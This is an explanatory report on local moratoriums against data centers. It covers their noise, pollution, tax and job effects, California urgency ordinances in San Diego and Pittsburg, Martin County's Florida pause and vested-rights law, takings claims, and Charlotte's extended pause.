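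A data center can comply with a noise ordinance and still keep people awake. Most ordinances set a decibel limit at the property line, using a scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, which carries further than high-pitched sound. A council can require a sound study before approval and another once the data center is running.

Air pollution from a data center's generators depends largely on whether they are for emergencies or for everyday power. A proposed 635 MW data center near Massena, New York, would have 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), and people there worry about fumes as well as noise. Diesel exhaust is harmful, but emergency generators sit idle nearly all year, so the number of generators is a poor guide to how much pollution neighbors will breathe. That depends more on how many hours the generators are tested and how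 often the local grid fails.

Gas turbines that power a data center full time are a more serious concern because they can run every hour of the year. In the Texas model, on-site gas plants nearly halved the increase in household costs, but they would burn their fuel near the data centers instead of at existing power plants.

### Jobs and tax revenue

A data center typically employs 20 to 50 people and pays technicians $54,000 to $80,000, according to a Charlotte city presentation reported by Axios. Construction employs many more, but only for a few years.

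Supporters argue that the wider effect on jobs is larger, and estimates vary widely. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), Dany Bahar and Greg Wright used about 1,500 facilities and 52 cancellations to compare places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Employment in data processing rose 56% over the first decade, but from a small base, so the gain was roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2% to 5%.

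Georgia Tech's announcement of a study by two of its researchers, Yue and Zeng, gives much higher figures: 3.5% more employment in the host county and 5% higher wages. In a county with 50,000 jobs, that would be 1,750 new ones. The Brookings estimate is more believable, because data center counties were already growing faster than others before the data centers came, and the canceled projects give a fairer comparison. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but a finding of modest job gains hardly serves them.)

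Tax revenue is a better argument for a data center than jobs. A county that assessed one at $1 billion and taxed property at 1% would collect $10 million a year, more than twice the payroll of 50 technicians earning $80,000 each. The small workforce also helps, because it adds few pupils to local schools and little traffic. The argument is much weaker if the county has granted an 80% abatement, a temporary tax cut meant to attract the project, because it would then collect only $2 million a year. Revenue can also fall over time if much of the taxable value is computer equipment. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for only five years.

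States often give up revenue as well. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings. Such exemptions can create conflict between a state and its counties, because the county keeps the property tax while the state loses most of the exempted sales tax revenue.

It is unclear whether developers need tax incentives. Bahar and Wright found that state incentives equal about 2% of construction spending in counties with hyperscale data centers, whose developers choose locations for power, land and fiber. The share is 62% in counties with colocation centers, which rent space to many companies and create fewer jobs. Kay and colleagues cite other research in which incentives did influence where companies built, but without a matching increase in local technology jobs. A county negotiating with a hyperscale developer probably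 has more room to refuse a tax abatement than it thinks. Microsoft has pledged not to ask for property tax breaks, according to AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*.

### Which of these a council can regulate

| Effect | Who mainly controls it | What a city or county can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity rates | State utility commission; federal regulators for PJM's auctions | Set terms directly if it owns the utility; otherwise argue its case before the commission |
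| Water | Local water utility for connections; the state for withdrawals from rivers and wells | Refuse a connection the system cannot supply, charge for upgrades, limit evaporative cooling |
| Noise | City or county | Set limits, distances from homes and sound studies |
| Generator exhaust | State or regional air agency | Keep generators away from homes and restrict testing hours |
| Tax revenue | The state for sales tax exemptions; usually the city or county for property tax abatements | Refuse or shorten an abatement |

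State law can narrow any of the powers in the right-hand column, and it can also fill gaps that councils cannot. For example, a North Carolina bill, SB 730, would require contracts between utilities and data centers to protect households from the added costs. In June, Charlotte's staff could not tell whether the legislature was ready to pass it.

Electricity bills are the hardest of these problems to solve with a local moratorium. PJM spreads capacity costs across its region, so customers in a town that rejects a data center still help pay for one that connects 50 miles away. Noise and strain on the water system stay close to the site, so a council that rejects a data center does spare its own residents those problems.

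## How San Diego and Pittsburg passed emergency pauses

An ordinary zoning change in California takes months, and the new ordinance doesn't take effect until 30 days after final passage, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 36937*. Section 65858 of the same code lets a council ban a land use immediately, for 45 days, while the city works on permanent rules. Councils had used it against charter schools and duplexes before using it against data centers.

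San Diego and Pittsburg, a city about 40 miles northeast of San Francisco, passed 45-day pauses a day apart in the last week of October 2026. Both votes were unanimous. San Diego had no data center application to stop, while Pittsburg had approved a data center in 2024 that residents now wanted the council to stop.

### What section 65858 requires

The text of the section, which the legal publisher FindLaw has online, covers counties and all cities. A council that uses it goes through these steps:

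1. It identifies the rules it is working on. The pause can cover only uses that might conflict with a plan or zoning proposal that the city is studying, or intends to study within a reasonable time.
2. It makes two findings in the ordinance itself. One is that the city faces a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The other is that approving more permits would result in that threat.
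3. It adopts the ordinance by a four-fifths vote. It can skip the notice and hearings that a zoning change normally needs.
4. Ten days before the 45 days run out, it issues a written report on what the city has done about the problem.
5. To extend the pause, it publishes a notice, holds a public hearing, makes the findings again and wins another four-fifths vote. The first extension can last up to 10 months and 15 days, and the second up to a year. It cannot pass a third.

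The first 45 days and the first extension add up to a year, and the second extension brings the total to two years. A council that gives notice and holds a hearing before its first vote also starts with 45 days, but it can then reach the two-year limit with a single extension of 22 months and 15 days.

Counting from the day of each vote, the deadlines for three of October's pauses are:

| City | Vote | Report due | 45 days end | Longest first extension ends | Two-year limit |
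|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 6, 2026 | November 10 | November 20 | October 5, 2027 | October 2028 |
| Pittsburg | October 26, 2026 | November 30 | December 10 | October 25, 2027 | October 2028 |
| San Diego | October 27, 2026 | December 1 | December 11 | October 26, 2027 | October 2028 |

San Francisco's supervisors voted on November 17, three days before their deadline, to extend their pause by ten months (Newman, 2026, *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months*).

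Under California's four-fifths rule, San Diego's nine-member council needs eight votes and Pittsburg's five-member council needs four, so two opponents could have blocked the pause in either city. Memphis's 7–5 vote in October would have failed under that rule.

A council also can't keep a pause going by passing a new 45-day ordinance whenever the old one runs out. A later ordinance that covers the same property ends when the first one does. Once a pause has lapsed, the council can adopt another only in response to a different event or set of circumstances. A city that misses its hearing deadline may therefore have no quick way to restore the pause.

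The legislature made it harder to extend a pause that stops projects in which apartments or other multifamily housing make up at least a third of the floor area. To extend one, the council has to show a specific, measurable harm to health or safety and rule out any less restrictive remedy. Most data center proposals contain no housing, so this rule seldom affects them, but it could matter for a data center in a large mixed-use project.

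Councils also choose how much of the permit process to stop. Imperial County, in the desert east of San Diego, passed a 45-day urgency ordinance in June and extended it to 365 days in July, inewsource (2026) reported. The county still accepts and processes data center applications during the pause but can't approve them. That saves a developer some time if the new rules allow the project. It also fits the wording of section 65858, which requires the council to find that harm would come from approving permits, not from processing applications.

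### The proposal for the Navy's land in San Diego

The Navy wants to redevelop a 70-acre campus in San Diego's Midway District, next to Old Town. The campus houses the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, or NAVWAR. Earlier proposals for the site included housing.

On October 15, Voice of San Diego reported in *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) that public records showed Doug Manchester's development firm had been talking to the region's energy utilities about a 400 MW data center at the NAVWAR site. At half load, the data center would use as much electricity as 167,000 homes. Manchester, a local financier, used to own the *Union-Tribune*, San Diego's daily newspaper. On October 16, Voice of San Diego's *Data Center Pitched for Downtown San Diego* (2026) described the project as potentially the largest AI data center in California.

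*San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus* (Bowen, 2026) reports that the Navy's chosen development team acknowledged it was considering a data center. The project had gone no further, but San Diego's lawmakers already opposed it, and residents worried about their utility bills, the power grid and the loss of land for affordable housing.

Mayor Todd Gloria signed an executive order on October 22 that called for a moratorium. "We cannot allow a rapidly expanding industry to get ahead of the rules," Gloria said in a statement. City departments were to spend 180 days writing permanent regulations on where data centers could go and how they could operate, according to KOGO News' *Temporary Freeze On San Diego Data Centers* (2026). The council voted for the pause on October 27, twelve days after the first story about the site.

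Under section 65858, only the legislative body can adopt an interim ordinance, and only with the required findings. A mayor can tell city staff what to work on, but an order by itself would be a weak basis for refusing a permit. If the city relied on that section, the 45 days began with the council's vote. KPBS reported that Gloria thanked the council for its "unanimous ratification," which suggests that his order had already created the moratorium.

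### How long San Diego's pause can last

San Diego almost certainly relied on section 65858. The reported terms of its pause match the section, since it was an emergency measure that lasted 45 days and could be renewed. The unanimous vote also cleared the four-fifths threshold. San Diego is a charter city, so it runs its municipal affairs under a charter approved by its voters and is free of many of the state's rules for cities, but section 65858 explicitly includes charter cities.

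Sitton reported that the council could renew the pause "for the next 20 months," but Section 65858 allows up to 22 months and 15 days of extensions after the first 45 days, whichever version of the procedure a council uses. Escondido, in the same county, described its options as extensions of 10 and 12 months, or 22 in all, leaving out the extra 15 days. No combination of the full extensions comes to 20 months. San Diego's council could lawfully have set a shorter limit, but the number may be a mistake. If the ordinance sets no shorter limit, the pause can run until late October 2028.

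The council needs at least one extension to carry out the mayor's plan. The 180 days for writing regulations run until late April 2027, more than four months after the pause is due to end on December 11. California generally requires at least ten days' notice of a public hearing on zoning, so the notice of an extension hearing and the council's written report were due by about December 1. Local news outlets had not reported an extension by early December. An extension seems to have solid political support, since no council member voted against the original pause.

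### Why the city has little power over the Navy's site

The day before the vote, Elmer (2026) wrote in *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* that San Diego's city hall would be "near powerless" to stop the project. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state and local law, and the Supreme Court has long held that states can't regulate the federal government's own activities unless Congress clearly allows it. Cities get their zoning power from the state, so the same limit applies to them. If the Navy built a data center for its own use, San Diego could not require a permit for it, so a moratorium on permits would not stop it.

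The law is less settled for a private company that builds a commercial data center on land it leases from the Navy. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest, because the state could use the permit to impose environmental conditions. But the majority assumed that federal law barred the state from planning how the forest land could be used. A moratorium on data centers is much closer to land-use planning than to a pollution limit, so the city would probably lose if it applied the pause to a leased site. If the Navy sold the land, the new owner would normally need the city's approval.

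The city has some influence through what it controls outside the site. It owns the water and sewer systems, and a 400 MW data center with evaporative cooling would be a very large customer. Work under city streets might also need the city's approval. The city has no such influence over electricity because it doesn't own the electric utility.

Other communities near military bases have the same problem. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Pentagon to look for sites on its installations that it could lease for data centers. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) describes local officials caught between neighbors' complaints and their towns' traditional support for the military. One potential site, near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, includes part of a recreation area that military families use.

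On October 29, two days after the council's vote, the four Democrats who represent the San Diego area in the House said they would introduce a bill to stop the NAVWAR data center from going ahead without local government consent. Representative Sara Jacobs called the project "a bait and switch" because the community had been expecting housing and parks, according to Horton (2026), in *San Diego congressional Democrats vow legislation to block NAVWAR data center*. Such a bill would fix the legal problem directly, since Congress can agree to local control. Its chances look poor because it would have to pass both chambers and be signed by a president who wants data centers on federal property. It might have a better chance if its sponsors can attach it to something larger, such as the annual defense bill.

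The pause covers the permitting, approval and development of data centers within city limits, according to KESQ. In practice, that means private land and land the city owns. The pause probably does not apply to the NAVWAR project, which prompted the vote, but a developer who wants to build on an industrial lot elsewhere in San Diego now has to wait. The vote was still useful to the project's opponents because it put the whole council on record. Jacobs cited the opposition of the mayor and council when she announced the bill.

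### Pittsburg's pause, two years after the approval

Pittsburg's project is on ordinary city land, and the city had full power to refuse it. In 2024 the city approved a three-story, 96 MW data center on the former Delta View Golf Course, near a middle school and sports courts. The building would use recycled water for cooling and have 37 diesel backup generators. It is the first approved part of a three-phase development called the Pittsburg Technology Park, a name some residents consider misleading, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Hundreds show up at Pittsburg City Council meeting opposing data center development* (2026).

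Most of the opposition came after the approval. On June 15, 2026, more than 300 residents went to a council meeting to ask for a ban on the project, and the council heard more than 100 comments against it over two and a half hours. Teachers, school district leaders, parents and a local activist group spoke. Amhari Perkins, a mother of two, had learned about the data center from a council member's Facebook post. Her Change.org petition had collected 13,000 signatures in a week, though signers didn't have to live in Pittsburg.

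Pittsburg met its legal duty to notify the public by posting notices in places such as the library and City Hall. Jordan Davis, the city's director of community and economic development, said it had gone "above and beyond" that with public hearings and email blasts. Davis also argued that the project's taxes would help pay for road paving and youth soccer fields. But Mark Linde, a lifelong resident who had followed the plans since 2018 and attended many of the meetings, complained that residents had too little say in the decision. Both accounts are plausible, since a notice at City Hall about a technology park in 2024 would not have alarmed many people, while the mention of a "data center" drew a full room two years later.

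In June, Linde asked the council for a citizens' oversight committee and a two-year moratorium, the longest that section 65858 allows. Mayor Dionne Adams promised to follow up but gave no timeline. The council adopted a 45-day pause more than four months later, at a special meeting on October 26, according to *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium amidst heated pushback* (Quintana, 2026).

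Hughes (2026) reported in *Pittsburg approves 45-day moratorium on data centers amid public backlash* that the pause covers future construction phases. Residents at that meeting had urged the council to halt the project itself, Avaio Perseus. The pause therefore appears to affect only later phases of the development and any new proposals elsewhere in the city, not the 96 MW building.

Section 65858 is poorly suited to undoing an approval the city has already given, because the council has to find that approving *additional* permits would cause harm. Pittsburg would need another legal ground to revoke the 2024 approval, and the developer could sue for its losses. The lawsuit's strength would depend on how much work the developer had done. In California, an owner generally gets a vested right only after obtaining a building permit and doing substantial work in reliance on it, a rule the state's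 supreme court confirmed in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976).

*Contra Costa Cities Race to Ban Data Centers* (2026), an unsigned article on the local site Focal News, reported that Pittsburg's pause was still in force on November 30. Nearby Richmond also had a moratorium. Oakley, a few miles east of Pittsburg, had banned data centers permanently, as has Monterey Park, near Los Angeles. Pittsburg's 45-day pause ends on December 10. Local outlets had not reported an extension there or in San Diego by early December.

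San Jose's council passed a temporary ban on November 17, three weeks later than San Diego or Pittsburg. It acted under growing public pressure, and the city is now writing new standards for data centers, according to Menconi (2026), in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*. Like San Diego, San Jose passed its pause before writing the rules, but it was responding to an industry already growing in the city rather than to one surprising proposal on federal land.

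### Whether a city can declare an emergency before anyone applies

Pittsburg is the best argument for acting early. Once a council has approved a project, it can pause only later projects, however many people object. A council that acts before anyone applies can write citywide rules without a particular developer in mind, so it is harder for anyone to claim later that the rules singled them out. Acting early also costs owners less, because a company that has not applied has usually spent little on designs and studies. That weakens any claim under *Tahoe-Sierra* that the pause is a taking.

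Cities in California have less reason to fear a rush of applications than cities in many other states. Under the *Avco* rule, filing an application does not usually protect a developer from new zoning, so a council that takes six months to write rules can normally apply them to projects that arrive in the meantime. However, some subdivision maps lock in the rules in force when the city accepted the application as complete, and a developer can negotiate a contract with the city to do the same. By-right projects are also a risk, because the city may have to issue the building permit before the new rules are ready, and the developer can then start work.

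But the earlier a council acts, the harder it is to show a "current and immediate threat." In the leading case, the city council of Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, used section 65858 in September 2016 to stop new charter schools for 45 days, then extended the pause by 10 months and 15 days. Six of the city's twenty schools were charters. The council blamed them for problems with traffic, parking and noise, and wanted time to write standards for new ones. As evidence of an immediate threat, the city cited at least five inquiries about opening charter schools and "several serious sit down discussions" with their representatives. An association of charter schools sued.

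The court of appeal ruled in 2019 that the ordinance was invalid. It relied on *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court*, a 1999 decision about a housing subdivision, which held that even a filed application was not an immediate threat because the city could still reject it after review. The 2019 court reasoned that inquiries and meetings before an application were therefore not an immediate threat either, according to *Possibility of Further Applications for New Charter Schools* (2019), a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie.

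Courts have upheld urgency ordinances when an approval was close or the stakes were very high. The California Attorney General (2023) gave an example of each in a letter to every city and county in the state. In a Redding case, a pending permit counted as an immediate threat because the city would otherwise have approved it within 30 days. In the other case, Sutter County wanted to preserve a countywide vote on a proposed plan amendment that would have allowed a new community of 140,000 people in a county of 65,000.

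The letter was about housing, and much of it warned cities against using urgency ordinances to get around state housing laws. Those warnings do not apply to data centers, because no such laws protect them. The test for immediacy still applies because it comes from section 65858 itself.

San Diego's finding looks vulnerable by that test. The only known project had only reached talks with utilities, which is close to the "inquiries, requests, and meetings" that the court found insufficient in Huntington Park. The council must also find that approving city permits would cause the harm, and the NAVWAR data center may not need any, a problem Huntington Park did not have. To defend the pause in court, the city would have to point to something else, such as districts where its code allows a data center by right and a developer could get a permit within weeks. Escondido's position is weaker still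 because no data center developer had even inquired there when the city passed its urgency ordinance in August.

Pittsburg can cite a real development with two more phases to come, but its timing is harder to justify. Residents filled the council chamber in June, yet the council did not declare an emergency until late October, which raises the question of what had changed. If the developer was close to getting permits for the next phase, that would be a good answer. If the later phases still need a discretionary vote, the 1999 decision suggests that the council could have waited and voted no.

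A council that doubts it can prove an emergency could amend its zoning through the ordinary process, which takes months but requires no finding of an immediate threat and, in most cities, only a simple majority. Councils have little practical reason to take this slower route. A developer that hasn't filed an application has lost little and probably wants to stay on good terms with the people about to write the rules. A trade association might sue instead, as the charter schools did, but a lawsuit can easily outlast the pause. Huntington Park's extended moratorium was due to expire in September 2017, more than a year before the ruling against it.

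## The Florida project filed before Martin County's pause

Martin County, on Florida's Atlantic coast, took nine weeks to go from proposing its data center pause to a final vote, whereas a California council can stop applications on the night it votes. Before Martin County's final vote, a developer applied to build a very large data center along Kanner Highway, and the county will still consider that application.

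### From the August proposal to the October vote

Developers had already proposed several data centers in the area and withdrawn them after residents objected, according to WQCS's *Martin County moves forward with data center moratorium*. At a meeting on August 25, 2026, Commissioner Edward Ciampi said 38 of Florida's 67 counties had a moratorium or were considering one. He moved that staff draft a one-year pause for Martin County.

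The motion passed 4–1. Stacey Hetherington voted no because she was concerned about the county's legal position and wanted a presentation first. Another commissioner, Eileen Vargas, said the year was "not hard and fast" if the county needed longer to study the subject, according to WPTV's *Martin County commissioners move toward pause on data center development*.

In mid-September, the commissioners voted 3–2 for a compromise on the Hobe Sound rezoning, approving limited-industrial zoning instead of general industrial. Garcia (2026) reported in *Martin County approves limited-industrial zoning in Hobe Sound* that one commissioner worried even the compromise could let in a data center. Any industrial rezoning can become a dispute about data centers until a county decides where they belong.

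A similar dispute arose in Indiantown, a village in Martin County with its own land-use rules, where a company called SilverFox 606 wanted to build a data center. The company's lawyer told the village council on September 1 that the existing rules permitted one on its land, according to WQCS's *Indiantown council delays data center moratorium, fires village manager* (2026). The council voted 4–1 against a pause because it wanted wording that could survive a lawsuit (Garcia, *Indiantown council votes against pausing data center projects*, 2026). Within three weeks, the developer had resubmitted its plan with a "waterless" data center on less of the 606-acre site, according to WIOD's *Indiantown Project Silver Fox Data Center Proposal Re-Submitted With Changes* (2026).

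The county commission voted 4–0 on October 27 to give its own moratorium final approval. Many residents who spoke that day were worried about the Kanner Highway project, which they said was too close to homes and schools, according to WIOD's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

### The Kanner Highway application

The pause does not apply to the project because it met the county's requirements and the developer submitted it before the October 27 vote, according to *Data center still under consideration as Martin County moratorium takes effect* (Breckenridge, 2026). WIOD reports that the developer filed earlier, before the commission's first vote on the ordinance. The reports differ on which vote was the cutoff, but in both accounts the developer filed in time.

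Hussey (2026), in *'We need answers'*, put the project's size at 1.6 million square feet on November 20, but Breckenridge put it at nearly 1 million on December 2. The developer may have reduced the plan, or the larger figure may include more buildings. The project is very large by either figure, and the county's review will depend more on its power, water and noise than on its floor area.

Public anger grew after the pause passed. By late November, residents were raising health and environmental concerns about a data center near an elementary school and asking whether they would have any say in its approval. In early December, the commissioners were looking for ways to stop the project.

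### When a project is safe from new rules

States differ on when an owner acquires a vested right. Some protect a developer who has filed a complete application. Others require the developer to have an approval, and often to have spent money or started building in reliance on it.

| State | What generally protects a project | Application filed the day before a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A complete building permit application | Usually protected |
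| North Carolina | A permit application; if the rules change before a decision, the applicant can choose the old ones | Usually protected |
| Florida | Good-faith reliance on a government act, plus heavy spending or another major change of position | Usually not protected |
| California | A building permit and substantial work | Usually not protected |
| Maryland | A permit and a visible start on construction | Usually not protected |

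A rule based on the filing date encourages developers to rush, since they could submit an incomplete application and fill in the details later. Many places therefore protect only complete applications. The City of Charlotte, for example, says it exempts projects whose developers submitted "full and complete applications" before June 8.

Florida's rule comes from court decisions such as *Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood* (1976). An owner must show that the government took some action, such as issuing a permit, and that the owner relied on it so heavily that reversing it would be highly unjust. Buying land and paying for drawings usually isn't enough, because the government hasn't yet promised anything.

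The Kanner Highway developer therefore probably had no vested right on October 27. It seems to be protected by the county's decision to let earlier applications proceed. Not all governments make that exception. A draft ordinance for another Florida county would stop work until June 2027 on all data center applications, "including applications pending prior to the effective date." The draft appears in a July agenda posted by WWALS (2026), a river conservation group. Worcester County, Maryland, also put pending applications on hold, including requests already before its zoning appeals board.

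Martin County had practical reasons to be more lenient. Florida law gives a county 30 days to say whether an application is complete, and then 120 days to decide on it, or 180 if it needs a public hearing. A year-long freeze on a pending application would make the county miss those deadlines unless the developer agreed to wait. Letting the application proceed also avoids an immediate dispute with a developer who has already spent money on it.

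### How announcing a pause can bring in applications

A pause that exempts earlier filings gives developers a reason to file before it starts, because filing a week late could delay a project by a year. Anyone who followed the August 25 meeting knew that Martin County wanted a moratorium and would probably need to hold two public hearings first.

The timing of the Kanner Highway application fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Plans for a project of that size normally take months, so the developer was probably working on them before August. The announcement more likely affected the filing date than the decision to build.

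Florida courts let a local government refuse a permit because of a zoning change that it was already actively preparing when the owner applied. This doctrine is called zoning in progress, or the pending ordinance rule, and a state appeals court set it out in *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980). Martin County could have argued that its ordinance was pending from August 25, when the commissioners told staff to draft it. That argument would have been stronger if the county had announced the cutoff the same day.

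Neighboring Palm Beach County used this kind of freeze to stop new filings while staff drafted rules, according to Commercial Observer's *Palm Beach County Pauses Data Center Applications*. Commissioners then voted 7–0 on August 27 for a one-year moratorium on data centers that would draw 50 MW or more at peak. Brutus (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data* that the county will add up power use across a whole site, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a project into parcels.

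Palm Beach County's freeze did not cover Project Tango, the project that had caused most of the concern, because its developer had applied before the freeze began. Project Tango is a 3.7 million-square-foot data center planned for 202 acres in Loxahatchee.

The same thing happened elsewhere in Florida:

- DeSoto County approved a one-year pause on July 28. It does not apply to the rezoning applications for a data center project of more than 800 acres, which the county had earlier tried to fast-track, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026).
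- Citrus County's planning commission heard a data center application in March, before the county adopted its pause. The application stayed alive, with another hearing in June, and opponents planned half a dozen rallies, according to WWALS's *Citrus County Datacenter Moratorium, but application already in progress* (2026).

These cases arise because residents usually start demanding a pause when they learn about a specific project, and by then the developer has often applied. A council that wants to stop that project has to either write a pause that covers pending applications or judge the project on its merits.

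### What Martin County can still do about the project

On July 15, Palm Beach County commissioners rejected the change that Project Tango needed to its earlier approval. The dispute continued because the developer already had permission for warehouses and 206,000 square feet of data center. A later application would convert 1.2 million square feet of warehouse space into four data center buildings, according to Palm Beach County's *Project Tango*.

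Martin County's commissioners have the most freedom over the Kanner Highway project if it needs a rezoning or an amendment to the county's comprehensive plan, the long-range document that all its zoning has to follow. Courts give commissioners wide latitude on plan amendments, which are policy decisions, but less on rezoning a single site, which Florida courts treat more like a trial. The applicant presents evidence that the project meets the plan and the code, and a refusal has to rest on evidence too. The number of people at the hearing doesn't count as evidence, but a noise study or specific testimony from neighbors about traffic or flooding would.

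If the zoning already allows a data center there, the county may have only the site plan left to decide. Martin County's *Development Review Procedures* allows it to approve a site plan, deny it, or approve it with conditions. To deny the plan, the county would have to identify a standard it fails. Conditions such as greater distances from homes, sound walls or limits on testing generators are safer, but they would not satisfy residents who want no data center at all.

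The commissioners could also amend the moratorium to cover pending applications, but that looks risky now that the county has said it will consider this one. The developer could argue that it kept spending money because of that assurance, and Florida's vested rights rule protects that kind of reliance. That argument would get stronger each month the review continues.

If the county approves the project, Florida law lets neighbors sue on the grounds that the approval conflicts with the comprehensive plan. The best-known case of this kind came from Martin County. In *Pinecrest Lakes v. Shidel* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order to demolish apartment buildings that the county had wrongly approved. A data center developer there has good reason to wait until any such suit ends before starting construction.

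### Whether state law threatens the pause

Hetherington's legal worry came from Senate Bill 180, a 2025 law meant to help owners rebuild after hurricanes. As enacted, it applies to every county in the federal disaster declarations for hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton in 2024, which together covered the whole state. Until October 1, 2027, those counties and their cities may not adopt land-use rules or review procedures that are "more restrictive or burdensome." A rule that breaks the law is void from the start, and an owner who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

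The law also bans moratoriums in counties affected by those 2024 storms, but that ban mentions only hurricane-damaged property, so it would not cover most data center sites. The "more restrictive or burdensome" clause is the bigger threat to the pause, because a year without permits is more burdensome than the ordinary process.

County Attorney Elysse Elder told the commissioners in August that the question was a gray area, but that the newer law, Florida's 2026 data center law (Senate Bill 484), encourages local governments to pass ordinances on data centers. She said the two laws, read together, would usually "provide an avenue" for a moratorium. A letter published by Putnam County (2026) similarly argued that SB 484 explicitly preserves local authority, within limits, and said more than a dozen counties in north and central Florida had already acted.

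Elder's reading is reasonable. When two statutes conflict, courts often follow the newer or more specific one, and SB 484 is both. An opponent would answer that the legislature told counties to regulate data centers, not to refuse applications while deciding how to do so. Courts also try to give effect to both laws where they can, so a judge could decide that a county may write data center rules under SB 484 but may not adopt a blanket pause.

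The wording of Martin County's pause could affect its protection from SB 180. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) bases the county's moratorium on the state's definition of a large electricity customer. If SB 484 protects local control only over customers of that size, a county that also pauses small data centers has weaker protection from SB 180.

Martin County's pause will probably survive, but there is a real risk that it won't, and that risk affects when the county might adopt permanent rules. If the pause lasts a full year from the October vote, it will end on October 27, 2027, almost four weeks after SB 180's restriction on the 2024 hurricane counties expires. If the county doubts that SB 484 protects its permanent rules, it could finish drafting them during the pause and adopt them in those last weeks.

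Extending the pause could be harder. SB 180 also bars a county near the track of a future hurricane from adopting any construction moratorium for a year after landfall. A hurricane in the summer of 2027 could prevent Martin County from renewing its pause.

### What an owner can claim in court

An owner who wants to build a data center and missed the cutoff could sue to overturn the pause or sue for money. To overturn it, the owner could claim that SB 180 voids the ordinance, or that the county skipped a required notice or hearing. The owner could also argue that the pause has no reasonable purpose, but that would be difficult. The draft ordinance posted by WWALS cites *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (2004), in which a Florida appeals court allowed moratoriums that preserve the status quo and are rationally related to an effort to change development rules. Martin County is in that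 court's district, so its trial judges must follow the decision.

A claim for money would usually allege a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, landowners at Lake Tahoe argued that the government had taken all the value of their land for 32 months and owed them compensation. The majority refused to treat those months as a separate property interest. It also worried that automatic compensation would make ordinary permit delays too expensive and push officials to rush their planning.

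In his dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist compared the ban to a lease. The government would have had to pay to rent the land for the same period, and to the owner a ban on all use is much the same. He also counted the time that a court order had kept the owners from building, which brought the wait to nearly six years. His argument is strong for an owner who can do nothing with a property, but a data center pause rarely goes that far. The landowner can usually still farm the land, sell it or build something else the zoning allows.

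If a site is worth $20 million to a data center developer, a one-year delay reduces its present value by about $1.5 million, or 7%, at a discount rate of 8% a year. Under the balancing test that *Tahoe-Sierra* left in place, courts have often rejected claims over far larger losses. A permanent ban would give the owner a stronger claim. If the site were worth only $8 million for warehouses, the owner would lose 60% of its value, though even that might not be enough to win.

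Repealing a rule doesn't always end the government's liability. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County* (1987), the Supreme Court held that once a rule has taken property, the government owes compensation for the time the rule was in force. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), an owner can bring a federal takings claim in federal court without first losing in a state court.

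Florida owners can also seek compensation under the Bert Harris Act of 1995 when a government action "inordinately burdens" an existing use or a vested right, even if the burden falls short of a taking. An existing use can include a future one that is reasonably foreseeable and suits the land. The act generally excludes temporary effects, but a limit on development that lasts more than a year can qualify. This gives Florida counties a good reason to stop at one year, because a longer study like the one Vargas proposed could expose them to compensation claims.

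As in California, developers have little reason to sue over a short pause. It is unclear how many have sued over local data center pauses in 2026. Oregon's statewide pause has led to a court petition, and in Indiantown the prospect of a lawsuit delayed a vote.

Martin County's commissioners will face a greater risk of a lawsuit if they turn down the Kanner Highway project than they did when they voted for the pause, because a refusal gives the developer more reason to sue. In September 2025, Saline Township, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a huge data center. The developer and landowners sued within days, and the township settled the next month on terms that let the project go ahead.

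## Why Charlotte extended its pause for 11 months

In June 2026, Charlotte's council paused new data centers for 150 days. In October it added 347 days, so the pause could last 497 days in total. By then the city had commissioned research, consulted residents and set up a task force, but it had not proposed any new rules. It may also lack the power to adopt the rules many residents want, because since 2024 North Carolina cities have needed a landowner's written consent to reduce what zoning allows on the land.

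### The June vote and the projects it left alone

City staff briefed the council on data centers on May 11 and proposed a 150-day pause, with a public hearing on May 26. According to the City of Charlotte's June slides, twelve other local governments in North Carolina had already adopted pauses, eight of them for a full year. At the hearing, opponents of the pause called data centers critical infrastructure and asked the city to work with them on standards before stopping applications.

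The council voted unanimously for the pause on June 8 before a packed audience. Charlotte became the largest community in the state to adopt one, according to Hendersonville Lightning's *Local governments across state are pausing data centers*.

The pause did not apply to the biggest projects. A week before the vote, Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig told a council committee that the pause would exempt any developer who submitted "a full set of construction plans" before it began, as Montes Lara (2026) reported in *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported a warning that stopping projects already under way could leave taxpayers with legal costs.

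Three projects on the city's list were exempt from the pause: a campus of 300 to 500 MW, a second campus of 400 MW, and a 12 MW data center uptown. Staff had said the first campus might need 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. The pause stopped only one project, a 3 MW data center for American Tower in a building of up to 40,000 square feet. That project accounted for less than 0.5% of the capacity on the list.

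The pause was therefore mainly about projects that nobody had yet proposed. Staff also recommended exempting computer rooms that a hospital, business or government office runs for itself.

### What North Carolina requires for a pause

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* requires a public hearing and a written plan. It doesn't require a council to declare an emergency or win a supermajority, as California does for its 45-day pauses.

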